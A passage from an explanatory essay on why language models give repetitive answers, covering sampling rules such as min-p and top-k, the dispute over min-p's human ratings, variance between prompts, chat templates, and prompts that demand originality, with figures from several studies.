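| 1.0 | 97.9% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 93.6% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 67.0% | 7.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| 2.0 | 11.9% | 3.4% | 84.8% | 61.3% |

As the temperature rises, the four alternatives peak at about 8% and then fall, because most of the probability that "river" loses is spread across 50,000 nonsense tokens. Nonsense also becomes more likely in the rest of the text. A passage with fifty open choices has a 95% chance of containing no nonsense at a temperature of 1.0, 56% at 1.2 and 0.2% at 1.5.

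### Good words and bad ones, mixed together

The invented example is too tidy in ranking every good word above every bad one. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether 14 real models do this, and concluded that the bottleneck for diversity is calibration, which they divide into order and shape. A model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one, and good shape calibration if it gives each token a probability proportional to the number of valid responses that begin that way.

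To test the order, they took a partly written response, forced the model to continue with a chosen token, let it finish by greedy decoding, and had a second model judge the result. They repeated this far down the ranking, and at up to three successive tokens. For a story beginning "In", Qwen3.5-35B produced the following, among others:

- Rank 201, "Obsidian", led to a story about Obsidian City that got full marks.
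- Rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded".
- Rank 507 produced "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", again with full marks.
- Rank 35,007, "Darth", led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle, also with full marks.

Top-k, top-p and similar rules keep the tokens above some rank and discard the rest. A cut-off low enough to include Darth Vader also lets in thousands of errors, and one high enough to exclude the error "Ineeded" loses many good openings. These losses multiply with each token, so a rule that keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of ten steps keeps about 11% of the good responses.

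(A rare opening doesn't guarantee a fresh story, either. Two of the eleven examples in the paper, from tokens ranked 10,002 and 42,273, have a character called Elara.)

The mixing is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. A story passed only if the judge gave it at least 9 out of 10 on grammar, meaning and overall quality, so one that opened "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" failed with an 8. The judge's verdicts also matched human ones only 81% of the time, and random errors at that rate make any ranking look more jumbled than it is.

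Banayeeanzade and colleagues then measured how much variety each sampling rule could recover. They tried many temperatures and cut-offs, and kept the most varied result for which at least 80% of responses were valid. They compared these results with an "oracle" that, during the first two steps, allowed only tokens already labelled valid, and then let the model continue normally.

| Sampling rule | Average embedding distance | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) |
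|---|---|---|
| Oracle for two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Top-p did no better than plain sampling, while top-k, the crudest rule, closed about half of the gap to the oracle. The scores within each row varied a lot (standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15), so the order of the rules is uncertain. The oracle seems to have picked evenly among the valid tokens, so its advantage doesn't come from better ordering alone.

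The shape of the distribution can be a problem even when the tokens are in perfect order. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state, it ranked every valid token above the invalid ones. If the software was given the number of valid tokens at each step, it could discard the rest and raise the temperature to any level, and the answers were both valid and evenly spread. This method can't be used for a story because nobody knows how many tokens are valid at each step.

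Without the right cut-off, raising the temperature increases variety but also produces more invalid output. Suppose a model must pick a random digit, the ten digits are its ten most probable tokens, and each token has a fixed fraction of the probability of the one ranked above it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume this pattern of probabilities in their proof. At a temperature that gives invalid tokens 10% of the probability, the effective number of digits is 8.2. It falls to 5.6 at 1% and to 4.0 at 0.1%. At the 1% setting, the effective number of four-digit strings is about 1,000 out of a possible 10,000.

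I would be wrong to call all of this an explanation, though.

Shape calibration, as the paper defines it, is almost the same as even coverage, so saying that poor shape causes low diversity is nearly circular. The useful part is the explanation of why a single temperature can't fix poor shape. The cause of the peaks lies in training, and the paper leaves it to future work.

### How min-p works

Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p to make high temperatures usable. At each step, the software finds the probability of the top token, $p_{\max}$, and multiplies it by a fixed fraction, $p_{\text{base}}$, usually 0.05 or 0.1. It keeps only the tokens that satisfy

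$$P(v) \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

and then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws from them. The bar is therefore high when the model has a clear favourite and low when it doesn't.

With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 3, the threshold for the rainbow is 3.44%. "Water", at 3.4%, falls just below it, which leaves "light" with 80.9% of the probability and "sunlight" with 19.1%. For the battle, the threshold is only 1.19%, and all six listed tokens pass.

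Min-p is better at removing nonsense than at reducing the model's preference for its favourite words. In the metaphor example at a temperature of 2, it removes all 50,000 nonsense tokens. With a fraction of 0.1, it also removes the four alternatives, because each is only 7% as likely as "river", so the model writes "river" every time. With a fraction of 0.05, the alternatives survive and the probability of "river" drops to 78%. This is an improvement, but it relies on a clean gap between good and bad words, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues didn't find.

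At ordinary temperatures, min-p can be narrower than top-p. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of tokens with probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only the first.

Min-p clearly didn't eliminate the repetition when Jiang and colleagues tried it on their open-ended requests, with a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2.0. They report that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8, though fewer than before were above 0.9. The 81% figure overstates the repetition, because more than half of the pairs with different ideas also score above 0.7.

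### The dispute over the ratings

The original case for min-p included ratings by people. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write stories under different settings, and 54 participants rated sets of three from 1 to 10 for quality and for how different the three stories were. These are the average diversity ratings at the settings meant to give more variety:

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
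|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 |

Min-p is ahead in every row, usually by very little. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (*Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, 2025) point out that the reviewed version of the min-p paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. They ran twelve tests of whether min-p scored higher, six of them on diversity. Two of those six were significant at the 5% level on their own, but none remained significant after correction for the twelve tests. The lowest p-value among the six was 0.006, and the corrected threshold is about 0.004. The only result that remained significant was for quality, against plain sampling at a temperature of 3.

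The study failed to show a benefit, but it didn't rule one out. Although many people rated the variety, they all saw the same three stories for each setting, so the data couldn't have given strong evidence either way.

Nguyen and colleagues replied with a second study, which they say reinforces their findings. They had discovered that their software applied the temperature after trimming the list of tokens, which reduces the differences between the rules. With the order corrected, plain sampling and top-p performed very poorly at high temperatures, while min-p performed better. At a temperature of 2, they report diversity ratings of 7.80 for min-p and 1.37 for top-p set to 0.95.

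Schaeffer and colleagues believe that the 7.80 is an error and that the posted data give 5.80. A rating of 7.80 would be the highest for diversity in the study, while 5.80 would be lower than every diversity rating at a temperature of 1. They also object that min-p does better only where all the ratings are worse than a user could get by leaving the temperature unchanged.

The second study has a more basic problem as evidence about repetition, because participants read one complete story per setting instead of three and so couldn't tell whether the next would be different. They also gave incoherent text diversity ratings close to 1, so they seem to have been rating quality rather than diversity.

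Better evidence for min-p comes from maths problems, where Nguyen and colleagues compared 20 settings each of min-p and top-p on Mistral 7B. They measured variety only among correct answers, and min-p generally produced more variety at a given accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on the same problems and found no consistent advantage for min-p, but they measured only accuracy.

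The two sides still disagree. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings and withdrew a claim that 54,000 code repositories used min-p, but Schaeffer (2026) complains that the paper's central claims remain. Both sides' data fit the modest conclusion that min-p keeps text readable at temperatures where other rules fail. The small gain in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' table is probably the best available evidence on whether that text also contains more ideas.

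### Rare words in a million poems

If the models lacked this variety, no sampling method could find it. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for it by generating about 1.1 million poems with 16 open models at their default settings. They had models write 70,680 different prompts from combinations of 15 poetic forms and 248 topics, and each of the 16 models answered every prompt once.

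The poems are very repetitive in bulk. The word "light" appears in more than 40% of every model's poems. Ministral models open 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush", and "plea" appears in 26% to 53% of poems by Gemma models but in at most 2% of any other model's. When asked for a haiku about incarceration, models from two families began with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

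Yet every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, counting only rhymes within two lines of each other. The models seldom used most of these words. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of the rhymes, versus 12% in a collection of published human poems. That comparison overstates the difference because the human collection has only 1,442 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers more of the total.

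Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models are lazy rather than incapable, and that even "collapsed" models produce novel work without any special prompting or sampling. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes further than the counts of words, openings and rhymes, which don't measure whether the unusual poems were any good. Some of the rare words are mistakes, such as "unrelentless", which appeared in 20 poems by Qwen models. The prompts also differed, so some rare words presumably came from rare topics, and sending one prompt 70,680 times would probably have produced less variety.

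### What it costs to keep drawing

If a model can produce good alternatives but rarely does, a user can draw many responses without changing the settings and discard the repeats. This is the only one of these methods available for current models that don't let users change the temperature, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

An idea with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws to appear on average, and about $3/p$ draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. "Unrelentless" appeared about once in 17,700 Qwen poems, so a 95% chance of seeing it would take around 53,000 poems.

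Most users want several different ideas and don't mind which. Suppose 85% of a model's metaphors for time compare it to a river, close to the share Schaeffer's later audit found, and fifteen other ideas make up 1% each.

| Goal | Draws needed on average | If all sixteen were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different ideas | 87 | 15 |
| All sixteen ideas | 332 | 54 |

Drawing 87 one-line metaphors takes almost no effort, but 87 stories of 500 words each come to about 43,000 words, the length of a short novel, and a person or another model has to read them all to find the ten that differ. Drawing more also won't produce an idea that the prompt has made practically impossible.

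## Why prompts that share most of their content get the same answer

People who need many responses often write one long prompt and change a single detail each time. A teacher might write 300 words describing a story for a reading exercise, including the age of the class and the story's length, tone and vocabulary, and then send the prompt thirty times with a different name for the hero. Because the model and everything in the prompt that affects the plot stay the same, the thirty response distributions will usually be similar, and the teacher will get about as much variety as from sending one version thirty times.

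The effect of changing a prompt depends less on the length of the change than on whether it bears on a choice the model keeps making the same way. Changing "12" to "15" in a maths exercise alters the figures in the answer but not the method. If the model keeps setting stories in lighthouses, adding "in the desert" to the request should move most of them elsewhere.

### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

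The law of total variance makes this precise. Let $Y$ be any number measured on a response, and let $X$ be the prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])$$

The first term on the right is the variance among repeated responses to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. The second is the variance among the prompts' average responses, so it is zero if every prompt has the same average.

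For example, let $Y$ be 1 if a story contains a lighthouse and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of $Y$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a story contains a lighthouse. The table uses invented figures for three prompts that differ only in a name and three that differ in the setting.

| What changes | Lighthouse rate under each prompt | Total variance | Within prompts | Between prompts | Share between prompts |
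|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 85%, 90%, 95% | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.002 | 2% |
| Setting | 90%, 10%, 5% | 0.228 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 67% |

In the top row, the variances within the three prompts are 0.1275, 0.09 and 0.0475, which average 0.088. Differences between the three rates add only 0.002 to the total variance.

A similar split works for a whole set of ideas. If two prompts give idea $i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, a response to one matches a response to the other with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. This is exactly $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ lower than the match rate between two responses to the same prompt, averaged over the two prompts. Suppose a prompt with one name leads to three plots with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and the same prompt with another name leads to those plots with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. Two stories for the same name match 70% of the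 time on average, and two stories for different names match 69.75% of the time.

### Ten prompts about a plastic bottle

Haase and colleagues made this kind of split on the responses from their plastic-bottle experiment (12 models, ten prompts, 100 runs of each). Scoring software rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and each response's score was the average over its ideas. The researchers also counted the ideas. They then fitted the model

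$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

where $m$ is the language model, $p$ the prompt and $r$ the run. The combined term covers cases where a prompt works unusually well or badly with one particular model, and $\epsilon$ is the difference between repeated runs.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
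| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Combination of the two | 12.07% | about 11% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The figure of 36.43% might suggest that rewording a prompt is powerful, but several of the ten prompts did much more than reword it. These are the averages over the 12 models:

| Prompt | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.49 | 57.6 |
| One example included | 3.48 | 49.5 |
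| Think across domains, be bold and weird | 3.88 | 55.4 |
| Avoid generic ideas and repeated themes | 3.81 | 24.3 |
| Think step by step first | 3.46 | 61.3 |
| "You are the most creative person on the planet" | 3.89 | 20.5 |
| Different phrasing | 3.63 | 62.5 |
| No titles or colons | 3.51 | 46.3 |
| Different order | 3.59 | 55.0 |
| Typing errors | 3.48 | 55.6 |

The three prompts that stand out all ask for unusual ideas. The variance among the averages for the baseline prompt and the four prompts with minor changes (phrasing, colons, order and typing errors) is only about a seventh of the variance among all ten averages. Most of the 36.43% therefore comes from changing what the prompt asks for.

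Haase and colleagues describe the minor changes as on a par with the baseline, which is right for the typing errors and the ban on colons. But the rephrased prompt scored higher than the baseline with all 12 models, probably because it added a request for ideas that "go beyond typical uses". The reordered prompt also had an added request, for "surprising" purposes. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how original models are when they imagine a creature, controls the wording better. Its five rewordings leave out words that hint at novelty, such as "extraterrestrial", and words that narrow the category, such as "animal".

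The creative persona scored highest on average for originality, but its effect depended on the model. Grok 4.1's score rose from 3.52 to 4.39, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose only from 3.39 to 3.51. The prompt about thinking across domains scored almost as high on average without a persona, and it produced more than twice as many ideas.

The prompt accounts for only 4.22% of the variance in the number of ideas because the models differ so much, from an average of 11 ideas per response for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT 5.2. Haase and colleagues call the effect of prompts negligible, yet every model gave fewer ideas under the persona prompt, with reductions from 15% to 76%. Most users work with one model at a time, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the published averages and standard deviations imply that the prompt accounts for about 70% of the variance.

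### Originality scores and variety

None of these shares measures the variety of ideas. If one prompt always produced flower pots and another musical instruments, and the software rated both at 3.5, the prompt would explain none of the variance in originality. A prompt can also raise the originality score by making a model repeat one unusual idea, just as Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight runs of Parikh's census.

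The share for repeated runs is low partly because each score is an average over a whole list. If the scores of the ideas in a list of 50 were independent, their average would have one-fiftieth of the variance of a single idea's score. Two lists could therefore have nearly equal scores even if they had few ideas in common.

With the model and prompt fixed, Haase and colleagues found that the standard deviation of originality was at most 0.19 points, and usually around 0.1. They suggest that a dissatisfied user might run the same prompt again and get something substantially different and perhaps better, but with so little variation, another run is unlikely to raise the average score much. The originality score doesn't measure whether the ideas differ between runs, so they still might.

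### Requests that mean the same thing

Jiang and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 of their open-ended requests and compared the responses from 42 models. Responses to the same wording had an average embedding similarity of 0.821, compared with 0.781 for responses to different wordings of the same request.

Paraphrasing therefore lowered the similarity by 0.04. The remaining similarity is well above the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found when responses to a single wording contained different ideas. Some of the drop may come from wording rather than ideas, because a response often repeats words from its prompt.

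Jiang and colleagues print answers from three models to differently worded requests for a metaphor about time, such as "Create a metaphor that relates to time" and "Compose a metaphor centered around time". Every printed answer uses a river. When the request is for a paragraph about how the internet shaped society, the openings repeatedly use "profound" or "profoundly". Jiang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate repetition, so the examples can't show how common it is.

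An accidental paraphrase gives a fairer check. Jiang and colleagues reported their best-known request as "Write a metaphor about time", but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the models had received "Write a metaphor involving time", and then used "about" for their own responses. A river appeared in most answers to both wordings, 90.2% for "involving" and 80.5% for "about". The two sets of answers came from different models, which could easily account for the gap.

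All these rewordings keep "metaphor" and "time", the words that lead the model to the river metaphor. This is another case of changing a detail that barely affects the model's choice.

The decoding method can affect diversity more than the prompt's wording, even when a model rewrites its own output. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini rephrased a text for 50 rounds, each time starting from its previous output. Switching between greedy decoding and sampling changed the number of distinct sentences much more than switching between two instructions did. The comparison covered only those two instructions, though, and greedy decoding is an extreme setting.

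### Why test scores can change when the idea doesn't

These findings seem to contradict many studies in which trivial changes to a prompt alter a model's test results. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), for instance, reports both gains and losses in performance after paraphrasing, and finds that larger changes to a prompt markedly affect the range of vocabulary in the responses. A wider vocabulary within each response doesn't show that the responses contain different ideas, but the changes in performance need an explanation.

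Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical one. Inside a model, a prompt becomes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer of the network transforms in turn. If two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, the change in the log-probability of a next token $y$ is approximately

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \cdot (h_1 - h_0)$$

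The gradient $\nabla_h$ measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves. In this first-order approximation, the difference in log-probability between two prompts can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between their hidden states. If a model gave equivalent prompts nearly the same hidden state, that distance would be close to zero and the prompts would have to give nearly the same probabilities.

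Liu and Chu found the opposite. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. This allows a large change in the probabilities but doesn't show that one occurs, because the actual change can be far below the upper limit. The approximation is also meant for small distances, and 70 may not be small. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. That supports their account, but making two internal states identical should bring the outputs closer together whatever the original cause of the difference.

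They also combined 12 templates (fixed wordings around the question) with 500 questions from each of several tests. In nine of 11 small models, the template explained more of the variance in the logits than the question did. A template that raised every logit by the same amount would add to this variance without changing any probability, so the result doesn't show that the template matters more than the question.

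Typing errors moved the hidden states further than stray punctuation did, and replacing one to three words with synonyms moved them least. Yet responses to the bottle prompt scored 3.48 for originality when it was full of typing errors and 3.49 when it was clean. These results come from different models and tasks, but they would be compatible even within one model and task, because a shift's effect on an output depends on how probable that output was to begin with.

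Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of a model's favourite answer by 1, which divides its odds by about 2.7.

| Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 99% | 97% |

When the log-odds of an answer shift slightly, its probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)$ times the shift. This change is largest when $p$ is 50% and close to zero when $p$ is near 0% or 100%. If two letters are almost equally likely on a multiple-choice question, a small shift can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a model asked for a metaphor has a 95% chance of choosing a river, it will probably still choose a river after the same shift.

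Test methods sharpen the contrast. Haase and colleagues point out that studies of prompt sensitivity typically use temperature 0 and take one response per prompt. At that setting, a fall in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% can replace it with a different answer, though the same shift would hardly be noticeable in a hundred samples drawn at a higher temperature.

Rewording a prompt can also change the tokens a model produces without changing the idea they express. One wording might lead a model to begin with "Time is a river" and another with "The hours flow past us". Every later token may differ, but both responses use the same metaphor. The probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, so it can stay constant even when the probabilities of individual texts change a lot.

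Paraphrasing a prompt therefore tends to do least where repetition is worst. If several ideas are nearly tied, the shift in probability from a new wording may well change which is most likely, but if one idea has nearly all the probability, the same shift leaves it far ahead.

### The wrapper around every request

Almost all requests to an assistant share a piece of text that users rarely see, called the chat template. Before a request reaches the model, software adds markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start, often along with a standing instruction. Developers use this template during fine-tuning, so the model learns to associate it with an assistant's way of answering.

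*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction on five small open models and nine tasks. The bare instruction gave more varied responses in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short everyday stories, the average embedding distance between its responses was 0.19 with the full template and 0.38 with the bare instruction.

Its book recommendations changed even more. The entropy of the titles in 1,024 responses rose from 1.49 to 4.03. The paper's formula divides entropy by its maximum, which would keep it at or below 1, so these values seem to be unnormalized. If they use natural logarithms, the effective number of titles rose from about 4 to 56.

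Yun and colleagues removed the template in stages to find out which part was responsible. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout increased diversity only modestly. Using just the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, but it remained well below the diversity with the bare instruction. Similarly, Fortier and colleagues found that a few cheerful words in front of a metaphor were enough to make base models converge. Any text that resembles the start of an assistant's reply seems to lead a model to the answers an assistant gives most often.

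Yun and colleagues also tried picking one of several chat templates at random for each request, using a version of Llama 3.2 3B that they had fine-tuned. Responses to story prompts were hardly more varied than with a single template. The average distance rose from 0.425 to 0.430 on one set and from 0.365 to 0.367 on another. But entropy rose from 1.57 to 1.96 for news topics and from 4.21 to 4.71 for travel suggestions, so their conclusion that the templates share too much structure for mixing them to help is a little too strong. On travel and books, this model's responses were less varied with the bare instruction than with the full template.

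Some of the extra variety from removing the template probably comes from worse responses. Without the template, the same fine-tuned model solved 24% of a set of school maths problems, down from 39% with it, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Its score on a programming test rose from 16% to 30%. A reward model used to pick the best of several responses also rated those written with the template higher.

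Few users can act on these results, because commercial chat services add their own template. Only someone who runs an open model can leave the template out.

### Layout, tone and reasoning

Users can control the layout of a model's answers. One of the bottle prompts told the models to write each idea as a single sentence with no titles or colons, and 99.99% of the ideas contained no colon. The share of unique ideas was 5.9 percentage points lower than in the baseline, and common ideas such as "Build a miniature greenhouse" were repeated word for word more than 100 times. Haase and colleagues infer that limiting the syntax also limited the meaning.

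Their count of unique ideas can't establish this, because it compares exact text. Suppose one response contains "Mini greenhouse: cover seedlings on a cold night" and another contains "Mini greenhouse: keep herbs warm indoors". These count as two unique ideas. If a ban on titles turns both into "Build a miniature greenhouse", they count as duplicates, even though both already proposed a greenhouse. The ban may have exposed repetition that the longer format had hidden.

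The average number of ideas fell from 57.6 to 46.3 under the ban, mainly because of large drops in three models. Seven of the 12 models gave at least as many ideas as before, although Haase and colleagues state that the ban systematically reduced the number.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect on average originality, which was 3.49 without the request and 3.46 with it, but the effects again varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 76 ideas per response instead of 45, while Grok 4.1's originality fell from 3.52 to 3.30.

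Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, also tested tone. They rewrote 15 questions about values, such as whether it is more important to be honest or polite, in nine styles, including polite, aggressive, conversational and jargon-heavy. GPT-4.1 answered each version in a separate session. The same model then rated how closely each answer matched the answer to the original question, from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning).

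The average rating was lowest, at 3.11, for prompts with jargon and prompts that encouraged a quick, intuitive reply, and highest, at 3.67, for prompts that gave the model a role. The aggressive versions averaged 3.39, even though GPT-4.1 had given the aggressive questions a perfect 5.00 for matching the originals in meaning.

These ratings don't establish that style changes the substance of an answer, because Sotic and Kamps report no control in which they sent the original question again. Two answers to an unchanged question would also differ. If their ratings averaged about 3.5 as well, style would have had no effect, whereas an average of 4.8 would mean it had a large one. The ranking of the styles is also uncertain, since the gap between the highest and lowest averages is less than one and a half standard errors when the ratings are treated as independent. Sotic and Kamps also warn that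 using GPT-4.1 as both writer and judge could bias the scores.

The paper's close reading of one question is more informative. The original prompt asked for a ranking of six social values and got a single list with reasons. The aggressive version got a list without reasons, and the conversational version got several alternative rankings. A different order could be chance, but the change in tone plausibly changed the form of the answer. Changing how polite a prompt is still isn't a reliable way to get different values at the top of the ranking.

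### Two hundred ways to ask about a topic

In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) varied the request far more widely. They selected 200 templates from real ChatGPT conversations, all requests for information or informative writing, and inserted each of 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, into every template. The resulting prompts simulate many people asking about the same subject in their own ways, and the researchers sent them to 27 models.

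The study's aim was to estimate how many different facts people would learn from the responses. A language model split each response into separate claims, almost 70 million in total, and software grouped two claims together only if each implied the other. Embedding similarity would not have been good enough, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its denial have a similarity of 0.94. The study measured diversity as the effective number of claims per topic, adjusted for how fully each sample covered what a model might produce.

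Across the 200 templates, models that answered from memory gave an average of about 940 equally common claims per topic, while the first 40 pages of a web search for the topic's name gave about 3,110. The most varied model, GPT-5, gave 2,621, or 16% fewer than the search. Wright and colleagues put the gap at 18.6%, which is roughly how far the search is above GPT-5. The true gap is probably wider, since the web pages had too many rare claims for the samples to cover well.

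The 200 differently worded requests to one model gave less variety than 40 pages by different writers. The templates may still have added variety, but measuring how much would require comparing them with a single template sent 200 times, and the main comparisons are between models and sources. The templates probably added more variety than a set of paraphrases would, because they asked for different kinds of text.

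In a second condition, Wright and colleagues kept the same templates and topics but used software to add passages from the web pages to each prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. They partly shuffled the passages so that different requests would receive different ones. Adding the passages raised the average by about 657 claims, or 70%.

The gain from the added passages was also larger for groups of topics with more varied search results. The researchers grouped the topics by country, with general topics as a separate group, and the correlation across the 13 groups was 0.73. Topics about the United States were among those that gained most, probably because the researchers ran their searches from there.

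## Asking the model for something different

Rewording a prompt without changing the request usually leaves the model's most common idea the same. If that idea is a river metaphor, a user can change the request itself by asking for an unusual metaphor, a metaphor that isn't a river, or ten metaphors in one response. These requests change the response distribution in different ways, and only some reliably produce more ideas.

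### How each request changes the distribution

Asking a model for an unusual answer changes which responses are likely, but does not necessarily make them more varied. A model that compared time to a librarian in 85% of its responses would be as repetitive as one that compared time to a river equally often.

A request that names the answers to avoid would ideally remove them and leave the rest in proportion. If the banned answers have a total probability of $p_B$, every other answer $i$ would go from $p_i$ to

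$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_B}$$

The result depends on what was below the favourite. In both rows of this invented example, the river starts with 85%.

| Other ideas | Chance of a match before the ban | After banning the river |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen at 1% each | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| One at 12%, three at 1% each | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In the second row, the runner-up becomes the most common response, at 80%. Real models won't follow the formula exactly, because a ban is just more text in the prompt and can shift the other probabilities too.

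When a prompt asks for several answers, the model writes them all in one response. Each answer after the first depends on the ones before it, so the model can avoid repeating itself within the list. But a second list from a fresh session is independent of the first, so the two lists may be nearly the same.

### Demanding originality

In their September 2026 audit of the Artificial Hivemind results, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether prompting alone could make metaphors more varied. They compared the plain request for a metaphor about a topic with five alternatives, all fixed in advance:

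- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity and originality
- the plain request, after a sentence telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- the plain request, with an instruction to work out what most language models would write and then do something else

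The experiment produced 54,000 responses across 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 responses for each combination. One measure was effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the responses' embeddings vary in. If a share $\lambda_j$ of the variance lies along direction $j$, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_j \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j)$. This is the formula for the effective number, applied to directions instead of ideas.

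All five phrasings increased diversity. The poet phrasing had the largest effect, raising the average score for a single model's responses from 17.4 to 28.9, and the score for all 15 models' responses pooled together from 43.7 to 120.2. It also produced the shortest responses, so longer responses can't explain the increase.

A higher effective rank doesn't necessarily mean more ideas, because effective rank doesn't measure how far apart the responses are. Each model's responses were most alike on the topic of time, yet time was one of the two most varied topics by effective rank. Most responses stayed close to the image of a river, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

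Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also had a language model assign each response to one core idea, where it could.

| | Plain request | Strongest rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of classifiable responses | 48% | 34–35% |
| Most common idea, share of all responses | 39% | 18–20% |
| Responses that couldn't be classified | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97–3.99 |

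Rewording the request made the most common idea less frequent, which helps someone who re-prompts. The chance that two classifiable responses both used it fell from about 23% under the plain request to 12% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas didn't rise significantly. The smallest p-value was 0.39, which is what a sign test gives when the number rises for eight topics and falls for four. With only twelve topics, the test could have missed a modest increase.

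The unclassifiable responses are a bigger problem. If each contained a new idea, the rewordings increased variety a great deal. If they were all obscure versions of the favourite, its true share was 59% under the plain request and between 57% and 65% under the rewordings, so nothing improved. Neither extreme is likely. The rewordings probably moved responses from the favourite to ideas that the plain request already produced occasionally, and expressed them in more varied language. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the embeddings became more varied and the favourite less dominant, and they didn't test whether the metaphors were good. They also note that in NoveltyBench, a system prompt asking for novelty was only marginally effective.

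Early work on brainstorming found similarly small effects. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, had GPT-4 suggest products under $50 for American college students. They tried 35 prompting strategies, most of which asked for 100 ideas in a single session. With the basic prompt, ideas in the same session had an average embedding similarity of 0.377. Telling the model it was an extremely creative entrepreneur lowered this to 0.348. Adding that every idea must be different and extremely novel gave 0.354, so the extra demand didn't help. Offering a tip (0.374) or saying please (0.383) made hardly any difference.

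A three-step prompt did much better, at 0.255, close to the 0.243 for ideas from separate students. It told the model to list 100 short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different, and then write the descriptions. The comparison is biased in this prompt's favor, because the prompt ran on a newer version of GPT-4 and the researchers discarded the roughly 15% of runs in which the model skipped the revision. But it also did better in a longer test where both prompts used the newer version, so some of the gain is probably real.

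*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested a similar draft-and-revise prompt with a later model. The resulting ideas were clearly more diverse than the original GPT-4's but only modestly more diverse than GPT-4o's, and people working without AI still had the most diverse ideas. Prompting the models to be eccentric spread the ideas out, but clusters remained, much as they seem to have done in the metaphor experiment.

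### Banning the favourites

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared a vague instruction with an explicit list in their study of character names. Twenty models wrote stories in four languages, basing each story on five pictures or words. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no measurable effect. The chance that two characters shared a name rose by 1.1 percentage points (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.6), and it rose in 13 of the 20 models.

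The explicit list banned each model's own 20 most frequent names. To see whether other names became common in their place, the researchers split the chance of a match into a part from known names and a part from new ones. A name counts as known if at least 2% of a model's characters had it before any remedy, and as new otherwise.
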